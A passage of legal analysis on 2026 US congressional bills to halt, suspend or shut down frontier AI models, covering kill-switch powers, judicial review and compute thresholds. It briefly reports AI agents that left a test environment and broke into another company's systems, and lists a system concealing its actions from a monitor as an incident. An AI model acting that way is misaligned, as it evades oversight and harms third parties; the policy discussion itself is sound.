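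Under the bill, these emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another statute could authorise such a limit only if it expressly referred to this one. A president could therefore no longer try to use the Defense Production Act to halt a model on those grounds, but could still try export controls by citing foreign espionage instead.

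Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary could stop a training run for 45 days, let the order lapse, and perhaps never have to defend the reading of the statute it relied on. That makes the power quick to use in a real emergency, but it would also suit an official who only wanted leverage over a company.

The sponsors may still change the text. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the original bill would override state rules on AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, including laws in California, New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan published a revised summary on 19 November under which states could keep stricter laws, but no new bill text had followed a week later.

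### Bills that would stop something else

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to be able to "stop inference" (stop a model from producing output) and to "terminate user access" or "shut down" the system. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order "action proportionate" to it, which "may include" any of those steps.

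A Secretary might argue that stopping the training of the next model was also "proportionate". That wording is as open as the general draft, but the verbs around it all concern systems already in use, and the Court relied on neighbouring verbs when it read IEEPA narrowly. Opponents of a halt would also quote Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, who presents it in MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* as a measure that would not prevent companies from developing models.

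In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office said the Secretary could order the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower, because the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". However, the listed incidents include some that hurt nobody, such as a system concealing its actions from a monitor.

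Other proposals in Congress would not give officials a halt power at all:

- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make the largest developers submit models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It controls release rather than training.
- John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models to have a kill switch but leave companies to decide when to use it. Rand Paul blocked an attempt to speed it through the Senate on 16 September, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports.
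- Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban "superintelligence" and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as the journalist Maura Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

A ban enacted by Congress mostly avoids the major questions doctrine, because no official is claiming a power that Congress might not have granted. But someone would have to decide which systems the ban covered. A summary of the plan quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) defines superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". If the new department applied that phrase to models already on sale, companies would argue that it had claimed an enormous power based on a vague definition.

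### What Congress cannot foresee

The AI Kill Switch Act is a recent example of Kagan's point that Congress can't list in advance everything an emergency might involve. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that break-in, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the break-in began in a test.

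The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and that the agents had left that environment by the time they were inside another company's systems. The government would find it harder to show that the bill covers OpenAI, because coverage depends on the revenue a company earns from a system it offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model in question.

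Compute thresholds have the same problem, though it takes longer to appear. The FRONTIER Act uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same number as Biden's 2023 executive order. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models will fall below the threshold. The bill requires a review of the threshold at least every two years and mentions "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the official in charge may only "increase" the number, so she could not lower it even if a review found that smaller models had become dangerous.

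The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold by cost instead, covering systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the amount needed to reach this threshold also rises. The Secretary must "update" the definitions every year, which could correct the drift, but it is unclear how far an update may go. If a Secretary used one to bring in every small chatbot, challengers would cite Scalia's opinion that "modify" permits only modest changes. A safer clause would start at 10<sup>26</sup> and let the agency move the number up or down by rule, but never below 10<sup>25</sup> or above 10<sup>27</sup>. Those limits would show a court how much change Congress had accepted.

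Kagan's objection has less force against a halt law than it had in the student-loan case. A Secretary of Education facing an unknown disaster might need to change deadlines, paperwork, interest, eligibility or balances, and no drafter could list every adjustment. A halt is a single act that Congress can name in advance, even if it can't foresee the reason for one. Neither the student-loan ruling nor the tariff ruling required Congress to describe the emergency in advance, and Roberts never suggested that the HEROES Act failed to cover a pandemic. Congress can therefore specify the act exactly and describe the danger in fairly general terms, for example by stating the harm to be prevented rather than how a model might cause it. The FRONTIER Act does this only in part, because it states the harm but also requires that a model cause it in one of the ways listed.

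A general trigger has also drawn criticism. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary on the FRONTIER Act, objects that officials would learn a great deal from incident reports but could act only on large events. Rand Paul had the opposite worry about the Kennedy bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. A low trigger is easier to defend if the law covers only a narrow set of activities, because a rule limited to a few giant training runs can't apply to a doctor's software.

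Kagan would still have a point about remedies. An official with only the powers in the suspension draft could stop training but could not make a company disconnect a finished model, protect its weights from theft or hand over its logs. Congress could list those measures by name and add a modest general clause allowing "other measures necessary to carry out a suspension". Because that clause would sit beside an explicit power to suspend, a court would probably read it to cover inspections and record-keeping, but not seizure of the company.
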